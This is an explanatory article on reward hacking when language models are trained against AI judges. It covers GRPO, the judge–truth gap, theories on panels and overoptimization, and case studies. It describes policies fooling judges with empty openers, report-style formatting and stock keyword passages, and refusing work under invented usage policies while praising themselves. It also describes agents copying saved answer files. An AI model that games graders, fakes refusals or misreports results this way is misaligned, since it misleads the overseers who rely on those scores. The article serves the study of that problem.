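# How Training Against an AI Judge Can Teach a Language Model to Fool It

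## How a model is trained against an AI judge

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one partly at random. Developers first train the model to predict a very large body of existing text. They then train it on its own writing through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an answer, some procedure scores it, and a training program changes the model slightly to make high-scoring answers more probable. Researchers call the score the reward and the model being trained the policy.

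When a maths problem has a known answer, a few lines of code can supply the reward. Simple code can't assess the quality of a summary, a piece of medical advice or a research report, so developers may use a second language model. This large language model (LLM) judge reads the policy's output and gives a verdict or score, which serves as the reward. The method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Judges make mistakes, and training uses mistaken rewards in the same way as correct ones. Over many repetitions, training can therefore reinforce any output the judge accepts, including convincing wrong answers, false reports of success and text aimed at the judge.

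### One training step

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small policy this way in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*. Each step began with 32 maths problems. The policy wrote eight answers to each problem, 256 in all, and the eight could differ because a language model picks its tokens with some randomness. A judge then compared every answer with the correct one and accepted or rejected it. The training program then adjusted the policy, and the next step began with the adjusted model. A full run took 300 steps, or 76,800 answers.

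The adjustment used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO treats the answers to one problem as a group. The program calculates the group's average reward, then makes answers that scored above the average more probable and answers that scored below it less probable. The further an answer's reward is from the average, relative to how widely the group's rewards vary, the larger the change. An earlier method, PPO, trained an additional model to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory but requires more answers per problem, because each answer is compared only with the others in its group. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question.

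Only reward differences within a group affect training. If the judge accepts all eight answers to a problem, or rejects all eight, every answer's reward equals the group average, and that problem contributes nothing to the update. When the reward comes at the end, training reinforces every token in an accepted answer equally, whether it advanced the argument or just sounded confident. Training can reinforce only text the policy has written, so, as Lyu and colleagues point out, a flaw in the judge matters to training only if the policy produces text that triggers it.

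Rewards can be finer than accept or reject. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) sampled the judge's verdict eight times per answer and averaged the votes, so an answer accepted in six of the eight earned 0.75. The judge read the question and the policy's visible answer, but not the private reasoning the policy wrote beforehand. They also froze the judge, so it received no training during the run. Freezing the judge keeps the standard stable, but it also leaves the judge's mistakes open to exploitation throughout training.

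### From human feedback to AI feedback

RLAIF grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and developers train a preference model to predict their choices. The preference model then supplies the reward. RLHF typically needs tens of thousands of human labels, and *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, showed how to do without many of them. The researchers had a model write two replies to a prompt designed to provoke a harmful one, then asked a second model which reply, A or B, better satisfied a written principle, such as being less harmful. They wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each comparison. The probabilities that the second model gave to "A" and "B" became the label.

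The researchers collected 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness this way, added 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and trained one preference model on the mixture. Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant less harmful than assistants trained on human labels alone. The experiment also produced an early case of a policy overfitting its reward. After too much training, the assistant answered most hostile prompts with stock reassurance, telling the user "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

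*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), from Google, was the first direct comparison of the two methods. The team trained policies both ways and asked people to rate the results against a baseline trained without reinforcement learning. For summaries, people preferred the AI-trained policy to the baseline 71% of the time and the human-trained policy 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue the figures were 63% and 64%, and neither difference was statistically significant. In the harmlessness test, 88% of RLAIF's replies were harmless, against 76% of RLHF's. The team estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. These tests measured what people liked in summaries and conversations, so they are weaker evidence for tasks where a likeable answer may be wrong.

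Lee and colleagues also trained a policy without a preference model. A preference model learns from answers that the policy wrote before training, and as the policy changes, its new answers look less and less like those. In the alternative, called direct RLAIF, a general-purpose language model scores each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, and that score is the reward. People preferred the resulting policy's summaries to the baseline's 74% of the time. The judges in the two maths set-ups described above also provide the reward directly.

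Cost is no longer the only argument for AI judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton of Google DeepMind argue that nearly every task has some part that no program can check. Code can pass its tests and still be hard to maintain, and there are no tests at all for writing quality or open-ended research. An AI agent, a model that works through a long task by running commands and using tools, can also produce a record of millions of tokens in a single attempt, and people cannot read such records fast enough to supply rewards. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect current models to provide the rewards for training the next generation.

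At least one leading developer has used the method in a product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, lists reinforcement learning from AI feedback among its training techniques, alongside RLHF. The company's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the later stages of training only in general terms and names no reinforcement learning method, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much of a current model's reward comes from AI judges. According to a statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), many systems keep some human supervision to anchor quality.

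### Kinds of judge

Judges differ mainly in what they are shown and what they return. A pairwise judge compares two outputs and picks the better one, as in Constitutional AI. This suits questions of taste, where it is easier to decide which of two outputs is better than whether one is good, but it takes a lot of compute inside GRPO because eight answers to one prompt make 28 possible pairs. For this reason, the judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) mostly score one output at a time, from 0 to 9.

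A reference-free judge sees the question and the output but has no correct answer to compare it with. It has to either work out whether the output is right or score how plausible it looks. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that such judges mostly score plausibility.

A reference-based judge also gets a correct answer to compare with. Developers use one when the answer is known but can be written in many ways, because a simple text comparison would reject correct answers in unfamiliar wording. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports a small test in which GPT-4, then a leading model, graded answers to ten maths questions, twice each with the order of the answers swapped. It passed a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 trials. Asking it to reason step by step cut the failures to six, and giving it a reference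 answer cut them to three. GPT-4 could solve one elementary problem when asked separately, but the wrong answers it was grading misled it. Judges can still be fooled when they have a reference. Lyu and colleagues describe reference-based judges that mark a lone "{" as correct, or an answer consisting only of the words "Thought process:".

A rubric judge checks an output against each criterion in a written list. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model wrote between 7 and 20 criteria for each medical or scientific prompt, working from a reference answer, and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), the judge answers yes or no for each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the criteria marked yes divided by the total weight. Suppose a rubric has three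 criteria with weights 3, 2 and 1, and an answer meets the ones with weights 3 and 1. It should earn 4/6, or about 0.67. If the judge wrongly credits the criterion it missed, the answer earns 1.

These labels can overlap, since a rubric judge may have a reference answer and a pairwise judge may follow a rubric. In every case, a language model reads text and forms a verdict, so the wording of the text can change the verdict. A verifiable reward instead comes from a fixed procedure that compares the final answer with a key or runs a set of tests, so confident prose around a wrong answer can't change the result. Kenton and colleagues remark that anyone with such a key would train on it. They chose maths so that they could train against a judge and use the key, which neither the policy nor the judge saw, to measure how wrong the judge was.

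### False positives and reward hacking

Suppose a policy writes ten answers to one maths question, four of them correct and six wrong. The judge accepts three of the correct answers and two of the wrong ones. Each accepted answer gets a reward of 1 and each rejected answer gets 0, so the average reward is 0.5.

| Answer | Judge's verdict | Name for the verdict | How many | Effect of the GRPO update |
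|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accept | True positive | 3 | More probable |
| Wrong | Accept | False positive | 2 | More probable |
| Correct | Reject | False negative | 1 | Less probable |
| Wrong | Reject | True negative | 4 | Less probable |

The update encourages the two false positives as much as the three true positives, because the program receives only the rewards. The judge's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, is two out of six, or 33%. Its true-positive rate, the share of correct answers it accepts, is three out of four, or 75%. The judge's acceptance rate is 50%, while true accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, is 40%. Zhou calls this difference of ten percentage points the judge–truth gap. If all ten answers had been wrong and the judge had accepted the same two, the update would have encouraged only wrong answers.

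Error rates vary widely between judges. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several candidate judges with the majority vote of three stronger models on answers to 1,000 medical prompts. GPT-5 credited a criterion that the majority rejected in 4.4% of its verdicts, GPT-4o-mini in 10.3%, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller open model, in 37.1%. Qwen3-30B-A3B rejected a criterion that the majority credited in only 1% of its verdicts, so almost all its errors favoured the policy. These percentages are shares of all verdicts. False-positive rates as defined in the ten-answer example would be higher, because they count only the failed criteria.

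Random false positives do limited damage because unrelated wrong answers have little in common for training to reinforce. Systematic false positives are more serious. Suppose that both wrong answers in the example ended with the sentence "I have verified this result", and that this sentence tends to make the judge more likely to accept an answer. The update makes the sentence slightly more common, so it appears in more answers to the next problems, earns more undeserved rewards, and becomes more common again. This raises the policy's reward without improving its mathematics.

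Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gains reward through flaws in the measure of success, without doing the intended task better. This can happen with verifiable rewards too. Brown-Cohen and Kenton give the example of a coding agent that finds a way to modify the tests it is supposed to pass. When the flaw is an error by an LLM judge, the more specific term is judge exploitation. Brown-Cohen and Kenton think the problem is worse with a judge because convincing it is often easier than solving the task.

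### Lying, cheating and trickery

Accounts of judge exploitation often use words for human misconduct, which are useful if their meanings stay fixed. Here, lying means making a false statement about the work or its correctness, such as claiming to have run a test that never ran. Cheating means getting a pass without doing the task. Submitting a lone "{" that a judge marks as correct is cheating but not lying, because it states nothing. Trickery means including text that serves only to sway the judge, such as a note that the answer deserves full marks.

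A single output can combine cheating, lying and trickery. Liu and colleagues trained models on general requests, including creative writing, against judges that reason before they score. Some of the models learned to refuse the request, claim that it broke a usage policy they had invented, and add an assessment praising the refusal as appropriate. Getting a high score for a refusal is cheating, the invented policy is a lie about why the work is missing, and the self-praise is trickery. By contrast, an arithmetic slip that the judge overlooks in a worked solution is an ordinary mistake, although training can make such mistakes more frequent and harder to spot.

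All three words describe behaviour, whether or not the model intends anything. GRPO can produce this behaviour without intent. A policy may emit a strange string by chance, receive a reward for it and then emit it more often, without any internal representation of a judge or of deceiving one. A more capable model might represent the judge and choose its words accordingly. The text and the reward could look the same in both cases, so a rising score alone is not enough to tell them apart.

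## Theory: why training rewards convincing errors

Zhou argues that a reference-free judge mostly scores how plausible an answer looks, because for most reasoning problems it is harder to verify an answer than to recognise a plausible one. Looking correct and being correct usually go together, so such a judge can do well on ordinary answers, but it fails on wrong answers that read well. Zhou calls the wrong answers that a judge accepts the judge's "false-positive basin", and training can lead a policy to produce them.

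*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example of such an answer. The problem asks how many pictures three people drew altogether if Randy drew 5, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but added them to get 31 instead of 41. The judge, a model nearly five times the policy's size, accepted the answer. Wang's judges had to answer yes or no without writing out any working, which makes a slip in the last line of a tidy solution easy to miss.

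Zhou's claim is about how judges behave, so it needs empirical evidence. The best evidence is that a judge can often solve the problems it misjudges. One of Zhou's judges solved 93% of the problems on its own but accepted most of the policy's wrong answers.

### How large the gap can get

The size of the judge–truth gap depends on the policy's accuracy, the judge's false-positive rate and its false-negative rate, which is the share of correct answers it rejects. Adding up the correct answers and the wrong answers that get through gives the acceptance rate:

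acceptance = accuracy × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

Subtracting accuracy from both sides leaves the gap:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate

The gap grows when the judge accepts wrong answers and shrinks when it rejects correct ones. In the earlier example of ten answers, the gap is 0.6 × 1/3 − 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.1, or ten percentage points, as before. The gap is largest when the judge accepts every answer, and it then equals 1 − accuracy.

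Now take a judge that accepts 90% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of correct ones, and let two policies write 10,000 answers each.

| | Policy with accuracy 0.20 | Policy with accuracy 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 2,000 | 8,500 |
| Correct answers accepted | 1,900 | 8,075 |
| Wrong answers | 8,000 | 1,500 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 7,200 | 1,350 |
| Acceptance rate | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Judge–truth gap | 0.71 | 0.09 |
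| Largest possible gap | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The same judge accepts answers from both policies at similar rates, but 79% of the weaker policy's accepted answers are wrong, against 14% of the stronger one's. A developer who saw only the acceptance rates would think the two policies about equally good. Only wrong answers can deceive the judge, so a policy's error rate limits how much deception is possible, and a policy that is nearly always right has little to gain by being convincing. Zhou therefore multiplies the starting false-positive rate by the policy's error rate to get a warning score before training. This score correctly ranked the severity of hacking across Zhou's experiments.

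The ceiling follows from arithmetic, so it holds for a judge that flips coins as well as for one that scores plausibility. A gap below the ceiling is therefore no evidence for Zhou's account of how judges work. The gap can also be small when the judge is bad. If the policy's accuracy is 50%, and the judge passes 30% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of correct ones, the gap is zero. The ceiling rises if the policy gets worse at the task during training, as it did in several of Wang's runs, and this leaves more room for deception.

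### Random errors and errors a policy can learn

The formula describes a policy at one moment. Whether training then raises accuracy or raises the false-positive rate is a separate question, and Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give an optimistic answer. They treat GRPO as a kind of natural selection among answers and assume that the judge's errors are random, so that every wrong answer has the same chance of getting through, however it reads. The outcome then depends on a single number, J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. If p is the share of wrong answers, it changes at the rate

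−η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η sets the size of the training steps and σ is the spread of the rewards. When J is positive, wrong answers die out. When J is negative, they take over. Noise in the judge changes how fast the policy learns, and leaves the end point alone. Rad and colleagues checked this by corrupting test results at random while training a model to write Python, and accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of J.

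For the judge in the table, J is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. Under this theory, even the policy that starts at 20% accuracy should slowly approach 100%. Zhou's account suggests the opposite. Which outcome to expect depends on whether the judge's errors are random.

A made-up case shows why that matters. Suppose 40% of a policy's answers to a problem are correct, 50% are wrong and clumsy, and 10% are wrong and fluent. The judge accepts 95% of the correct answers, 20% of the clumsy ones and 98% of the fluent wrong ones. Its overall false-positive rate is 33%, and J is 0.62, well above zero. Training first drives out the clumsy answers, and accuracy rises. The wrong answers that remain are then nearly all fluent, so the false-positive rate climbs towards 98% and J falls just below zero. From then on, the judge accepts wrong answers slightly more often than correct ones, and over a long enough run the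 fluent wrong answers displace the correct ones. Rad and colleagues allow for this in principle, noting that the judge's error rates may drift during training and that their equation gives only the direction of learning at each moment.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested the distinction by adding errors to a perfect arithmetic checker. Random errors slowed learning but barely changed the final accuracy. Rejecting correct answers according to a pattern, such as a common way of formatting them, had much the same effect, because the policy learned to avoid the pattern. Accepting wrong answers according to a pattern did far more harm. When the checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one, its false-positive rate climbed to nearly 1 within about 50 steps. Almost every answer then earned the same reward, so GRPO had nothing to learn from and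 accuracy stalled. Halving the range of accepted answers, by keeping only those on one side of the correct value, lowered the starting false-positive rate but made the outcome worse.

Egashira and colleagues also had the checker accept any output that contained a chosen word. With "Certainly", the policy opened its answers with the word, still did mostly correct arithmetic, and stalled below the accuracy it reached with a clean checker. With "python", it learned to write code it couldn't run and then invent the result, and accuracy fell almost to zero. They conclude that the damage depends on how common the rewarded behaviour is at the start of training and on whether it goes along with correct work. Their checkers were simple rules with planted flaws, so the experiment shows what patterned errors can do to training, but not how often real judges make them.

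*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and found much the same division. Random errors mostly slow learning, while false positives that a policy can learn to trigger can stall or wreck it, sometimes even when they are rare at first. But patterned errors do not always get worse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied training on programming tasks whose tests naturally let some wrong programs through. The share of such programs stayed flat or fell during training, although close to half of the undeserved reward still went to programs with real bugs.

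### A judge that answers first

Zhou also works out what happens if the judge must commit to an answer of its own before it uses the policy's. It solves the problem, writes down the result, and accepts the policy's answer only if the two match exactly. To accept a wrong answer, it must have reached that same wrong answer independently. This can't happen more often than the judge gets the problem wrong, so

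false-positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy

A judge that solves 93% of the problems can accept at most 7% of the wrong answers, however persuasive they are, because it compares each answer with its own result, which the policy's wording did not influence.

The accuracy in this bound is the judge's accuracy on the problems the policy got wrong, which are probably harder than average. Suppose the judge fails on 7% of all problems and the policy fails on 20%. If the policy also fails on every problem the judge fails on, then the judge fails on 35% of the problems the policy got wrong, and the upper bound is 0.35.

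The real rate should be lower than the ceiling, because two models can both be wrong and still disagree. How much lower depends on how often they make the same mistake. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing. At a match rate of 60%, the judge with a ceiling of 35% would accept 21% of the wrong answers. Open numerical questions have many more possible wrong answers, so the match rate there may well be lower.

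The bound also works as a test. If a judge accepts more wrong answers than its own error rate allows, the answer it is grading must have influenced its verdict. Zhou told one judge to recompute each problem before scoring, and it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers, although the bound allowed at most 7%. Zhou uses the excess, 0.649, to calculate the minimum amount of information that leaked from the policy's answer into the judge's. This minimum is twice the square of the excess in nats, or about 1.2 bits. The calculation assumes that the judge solved each problem and then compared answers, as instructed.

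With this protection, the judge rejects a correct answer whenever it gets the problem wrong itself. If it can solve only a tenth of the problems, the ceiling on false positives is 0.9, which is too high to give much protection. The method also needs a final answer that two solvers can match exactly, which rules out essays and most research. Where the judge was capable enough and answers could be matched, Zhou found that training against such a judge kept false positives close to zero.

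### Why a panel of judges can share the weakness

Another remedy is to ask several judges and accept only what all of them accept. If three judges each accept half of all wrong answers, and their errors are independent, all three will accept only one wrong answer in eight. Zhou proves that if the judges share a sense of what looks plausible, a panel can't do better than this and will usually do worse.

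Suppose half of the wrong answers are clumsy and half are plausible, and each judge accepts 10% of the clumsy ones and 90% of the plausible ones, or half of the wrong answers overall. If the judges err independently within each type, all three accept a clumsy answer with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 and a plausible one with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. Across both types, all three accept 36.5% of wrong answers, nearly three times the 12.5% expected if their errors were fully independent. Once training has made all the policy's wrong answers plausible, a panel that requires all three judges to accept lets through 73% of them. A majority vote would let through 97%, more than the 90% that each judge accepts alone.

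The general proof gives each wrong answer a plausibility score, s, and assumes that each judge's chance of accepting the answer never falls as s rises. Since the judges' chances rise together, the average of their product is at least the product of their averages. Zhou extends the argument to every voting rule that accepts an answer when all the judges do and never rejects one because of an extra vote to accept. Under any such rule, the panel's chance of accepting also never falls as s rises, and the panel is almost sure to accept an answer when every judge is almost sure to accept it.

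Real panels may not satisfy the proof's assumptions that a single score drives all the judges and that, once that score is fixed, their remaining errors are independent. Zhou calls independence the best case because any remaining tendency to err together makes the panel worse. But judges could also tend to catch one another's mistakes even after the score is fixed, and the proof doesn't cover that. A judge that ran the code or solved the problem itself would not be following the shared score, and could veto answers that merely look right. Even under Zhou's assumptions, a strict panel is never more lenient than its strictest member, though it also rejects more correct answers.

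How far do actual judges err together? Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their majority counted as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

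9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

If the correlation stayed the same, adding more judges would never raise the total above about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the pairs, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, almost the same as the 71.8% of its best member.

Better models may not solve this. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. None of these studies trained a policy against the judges, and similar errors don't show that the judges all reward plausibility. The judges may instead have learned the same falsehoods, though either explanation would make a panel less effective.

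### The older theory of overoptimization

Goodhart's law is an adage, much older than LLM judges, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect for preference models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they treated the scores of a large "gold" model as the truth. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's choices, then optimized policies against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

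They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point with the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Writing d for its square root, they found that the gold score followed

d × (α − β × d)

when they sampled many answers and kept the one the proxy liked best, and

d × (α − β × log d)

under reinforcement learning. Here α stands for the early benefit and β for the harm that builds up. In the best-answer case the true score peaks at d = α/2β, and by d = α/β the whole gain is gone. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they stood up to more optimization.

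Gao and colleagues thought the two constants had different causes. Noise in the proxy makes the chosen answers worse than they look, but it can't by itself make the true score fall. They attributed the fall mostly to the policy drifting into unfamiliar text, where patterns the proxy had learned, such as longer answers being better, no longer held. They didn't expect their results to cover a policy that actively manipulates its proxy, because their models were too weak to do that. They warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

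*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve to methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate preference model. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that a common safeguard, a penalty for moving far from the starting model, can fail completely if the proxy makes enormous errors often enough. A policy can then collect unlimited reward while being no more useful than the starting model. The preference models they measured did not seem to have such errors. A judge that can only accept or reject can't give an enormous score, so this failure is more of a concern for preference models than for the judges in Zhou's theory.

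Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data to the picture. With M comparisons to learn from and a KL divergence of at most K, the true gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

Moving the policy further than log M supports therefore risks overoptimization. Adding data helps only slowly, because doubling the attainable gain requires raising the number of comparisons to about its fourth power. An off-the-shelf LLM judge has no such set of comparisons, so the law can't be used directly to calculate how hard a developer can safely train against one.

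In Gao's curves, training against the proxy helps at first and later hurts. Training against an LLM judge may not help even at first. Wang trained two small policies against a range of judges, in 12 pairings. The judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it, but average accuracy on unseen problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points in any pairing. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5 points when it was rewarded for correct answers instead, so using the judge probably prevented that improvement. The smaller policy made no detectable progress with either reward, so its lack of improvement can't be attributed to the judge.

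The two patterns are compatible. In the hypothetical example with clumsy and fluent answers, accuracy rises while training is eliminating the clumsy answers and then declines, much as in Gao's curves. If a policy's wrong answers were already fluent, its accuracy would decline without rising first.

### What the theory leaves out

Zhou's formula requires every output to be either right or wrong, but summaries and essays are neither. One could apply the formula to each criterion in a rubric, but the rubric itself may be flawed. Gupta and Joshi separate errors in the verdicts from errors in the criteria, and point out that a better judge fixes only the verdicts. A policy could actually meet every criterion and still write a bad essay, and the measured gap would be zero. Even in mathematics, someone has to decide whether a right answer reached by faulty reasoning counts as correct. Accepting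 it is a true positive if only the answer matters, but a false positive if the reasoning must also be sound.

The formula also treats all false positives alike, whether they come from one phrase that fools the judge every time or from hundreds of unrelated mistakes. Gupta and Joshi consider the lack of a theory of exploitable errors the largest open problem in the field. Lyu and colleagues provide part of such a theory. They define exposure as how often a policy produces a pattern multiplied by how often the judge wrongly accepts it, and use it to predict which flaw the policy will exploit first.

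## Accidental discoveries and tests of judges before training

Some of the best evidence that policies find such patterns comes from researchers who were training a model for another purpose and noticed a score that looked wrong. Nobody had planted a flaw in their judges, so these cases prove that judge exploitation happens in ordinary training. They can't show how often it happens, because few people write up a run in which nothing odd occurred.

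### A policy that stopped answering

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe how one of their own training runs collapsed. They trained the policy, Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 30,000 questions. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was about ten times as large and could compare responses with the correct answers. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply.

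The researchers then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. For 94% of them, it wrote only a single short heading of the kind that normally comes before a worked solution. Nearly all the other responses were similar opening phrases. The judge marked about 90% of the responses correct, although they contained no answers.

Neither the reference answers nor a small penalty for moving away from the starting model prevented the collapse. But anyone who read a few responses would have noticed that something was wrong.

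A single collapse could be due to chance. Gupta and Joshi describe another study that repeated its training with ten random seeds against a judge that could only accept or reject an output. On competition mathematics, five of the ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs.

### A layout that raised the score

A less obvious case appeared in April 2026. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes 16 training runs, which combined four starting models with four mixtures of rewards to teach models when to decline a question. In one mixture, all the training questions came from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, and GPT-4o compared each answer with the correct one.

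With this mixture, the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, made no visible progress for about 400 steps. Then the share of its HotpotQA answers that the judge accepted jumped from about 30% to about 95%. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions not used in the training, the share rose from about 5% to about 95%. None of the other 15 runs showed a similar jump. Su suspected an exploit because the jump was so sudden and also appeared on SimpleQA.

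Su first checked whether the accepted answers contained the correct answer or its main words. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the policy's answers, but only 6.7% contained the correct answer. The post doesn't explain why this acceptance rate is so far below the 95% on the training curve. Word matching misses correct answers phrased differently, but for the untrained model it found slightly more correct answers than the judge did (8.0% against 5.3%), so strict matching is unlikely to explain the gap after training.

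Su next tested whether the judge's errors were random by having GPT-4o grade the same answers five times. At least 95% of the answers got the same grade every time, so the errors were systematic.

The policy's answers had become longer and resembled short reports, with headings, bold type and bullet points. More than half of its HotpotQA answers included a section of invented background, compared with at most 13% in any other run. To test whether the layout mattered, Su asked GPT-4o to reformat answers from several models in this style without changing their content, and then graded them again. The untrained model's acceptance rate on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%, and to 20.0% when a newer model did the reformatting. The exploiting policy gained 10 points with GPT-4o's reformatting and lost about one point with the newer model's. On HotpotQA, both reformatters lowered its score.

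This is good evidence that GPT-4o favoured the layout, with two reservations. The reformatter might have added the right answer if it knew it, and Su doesn't report checking the reformatted answers against the correct ones. Reformatting also brought the untrained model only to 20%, compared with the policy's 31.3%, so layout may not be the whole explanation. The invented background could account for some of the difference, and so could length, since Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that LLM judges tend to favour longer answers.

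Su then replaced the judge's long, example-filled instructions with five lines asking whether the two answers meant the same thing, and removed the randomness from its verdicts. Su trained many more models with the new judge and never saw the problem again. That is encouraging, but the problem was already rare, occurring in one of the 12 runs, out of 16, in which the old judge supplied rewards. At that rate, 12 more runs would all stay clean about 35% of the time by chance, and 36 more would do so about 4% of the time. Su doesn't say how many later runs there were. The new judge also evaluates the models, so a modest exploit could look like progress.

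### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

A system can exploit a judge without any change to a model's weights. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) reports on several months of running agents that review contracts, check legal compliance and rate code. One model rewrote an agent's instructions, then the system reran the agent and kept the new instructions if the score didn't fall.

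One of the judges compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers and gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms. The optimizing model added an instruction to begin every explanation with a stock passage full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects, so this was trickery in the sense used here.

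Other failures came from the software around the judge. In an early prototype, the optimizing model replaced a code judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then produced text that the scoring software couldn't read, and the software silently assigned everything a score of 3 out of 5. Human scores clustered near 3, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the broken instructions.

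In another set of tests, agents found saved files containing the expected answers and copied the answers, which gave a perfect score on 47 contract cases. The same agent scored 68.1% without access to the files. One case revealed the copying because its expected answer was nonsensical, and no agent would have reached it without copying.

Wahi also tried to improve the code judge itself. On the 15 software directories used for tuning, the judge's scores exactly matched those of senior engineers 80% of the time. On the full set of 54, which included those 15, the match rate was 51.9%. These rates imply that the judge matched 12 of the 15 tuning directories but only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. A developer who had looked only at the tuning set would have trusted the judge far too much. Some of the drop may come from the labels, however, because engineers scored only the 15 tuning directories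 and a model tuned to imitate them scored the rest.

When the judge was wrong, it also tended to score too high. It gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a service that would run out of memory under sustained load, and praised its conventional naming, while the human expert gave it 1. It described code that silently discarded every error as "defensive". An optimizer can exploit errors that lean in one direction. All the models in Wahi's report come from one developer's family, most of the test sets have fewer than 20 cases, and the pass rates come from single runs, so the report is stronger evidence that these failures happen than of how often they happen.

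### Giving judges answers with nothing in them

After their run collapsed, Zhao and colleagues tested how widespread the weakness was. They submitted each of ten responses with no content as the answer to every question in five collections, about 18,000 questions in all. Some responses were just a blank or a punctuation mark, and the others were conventional openings to a solution, in four languages. They gave the judges the correct answers and instructed the general-purpose models to reject anything unclear or incomplete. None of the responses contained an answer, so every acceptance was a false positive.

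The table gives each judge's average false-positive rate and its highest rate for any combination of response and collection. The last column gives Cohen's kappa, which measures how well the judge agreed with people on 500 ordinary answers. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The researchers did not report kappa for two of the models.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Worst case | Agreement with people |
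|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% | – |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B retrained as a grader | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as closely as GPT-4o did, but accepted empty answers more than four times as often. A developer who chose a judge by its accuracy on normal answers would see little difference between the two models.

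The rates also depended on the questions, but harder questions didn't consistently raise or lower them. GPT-4o accepted 21.5% of the empty answers to primary-school arithmetic problems and 3.6% of the empty answers to problems from the AIME, a hard competition for school students. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 4.7% and 28.2%, respectively.

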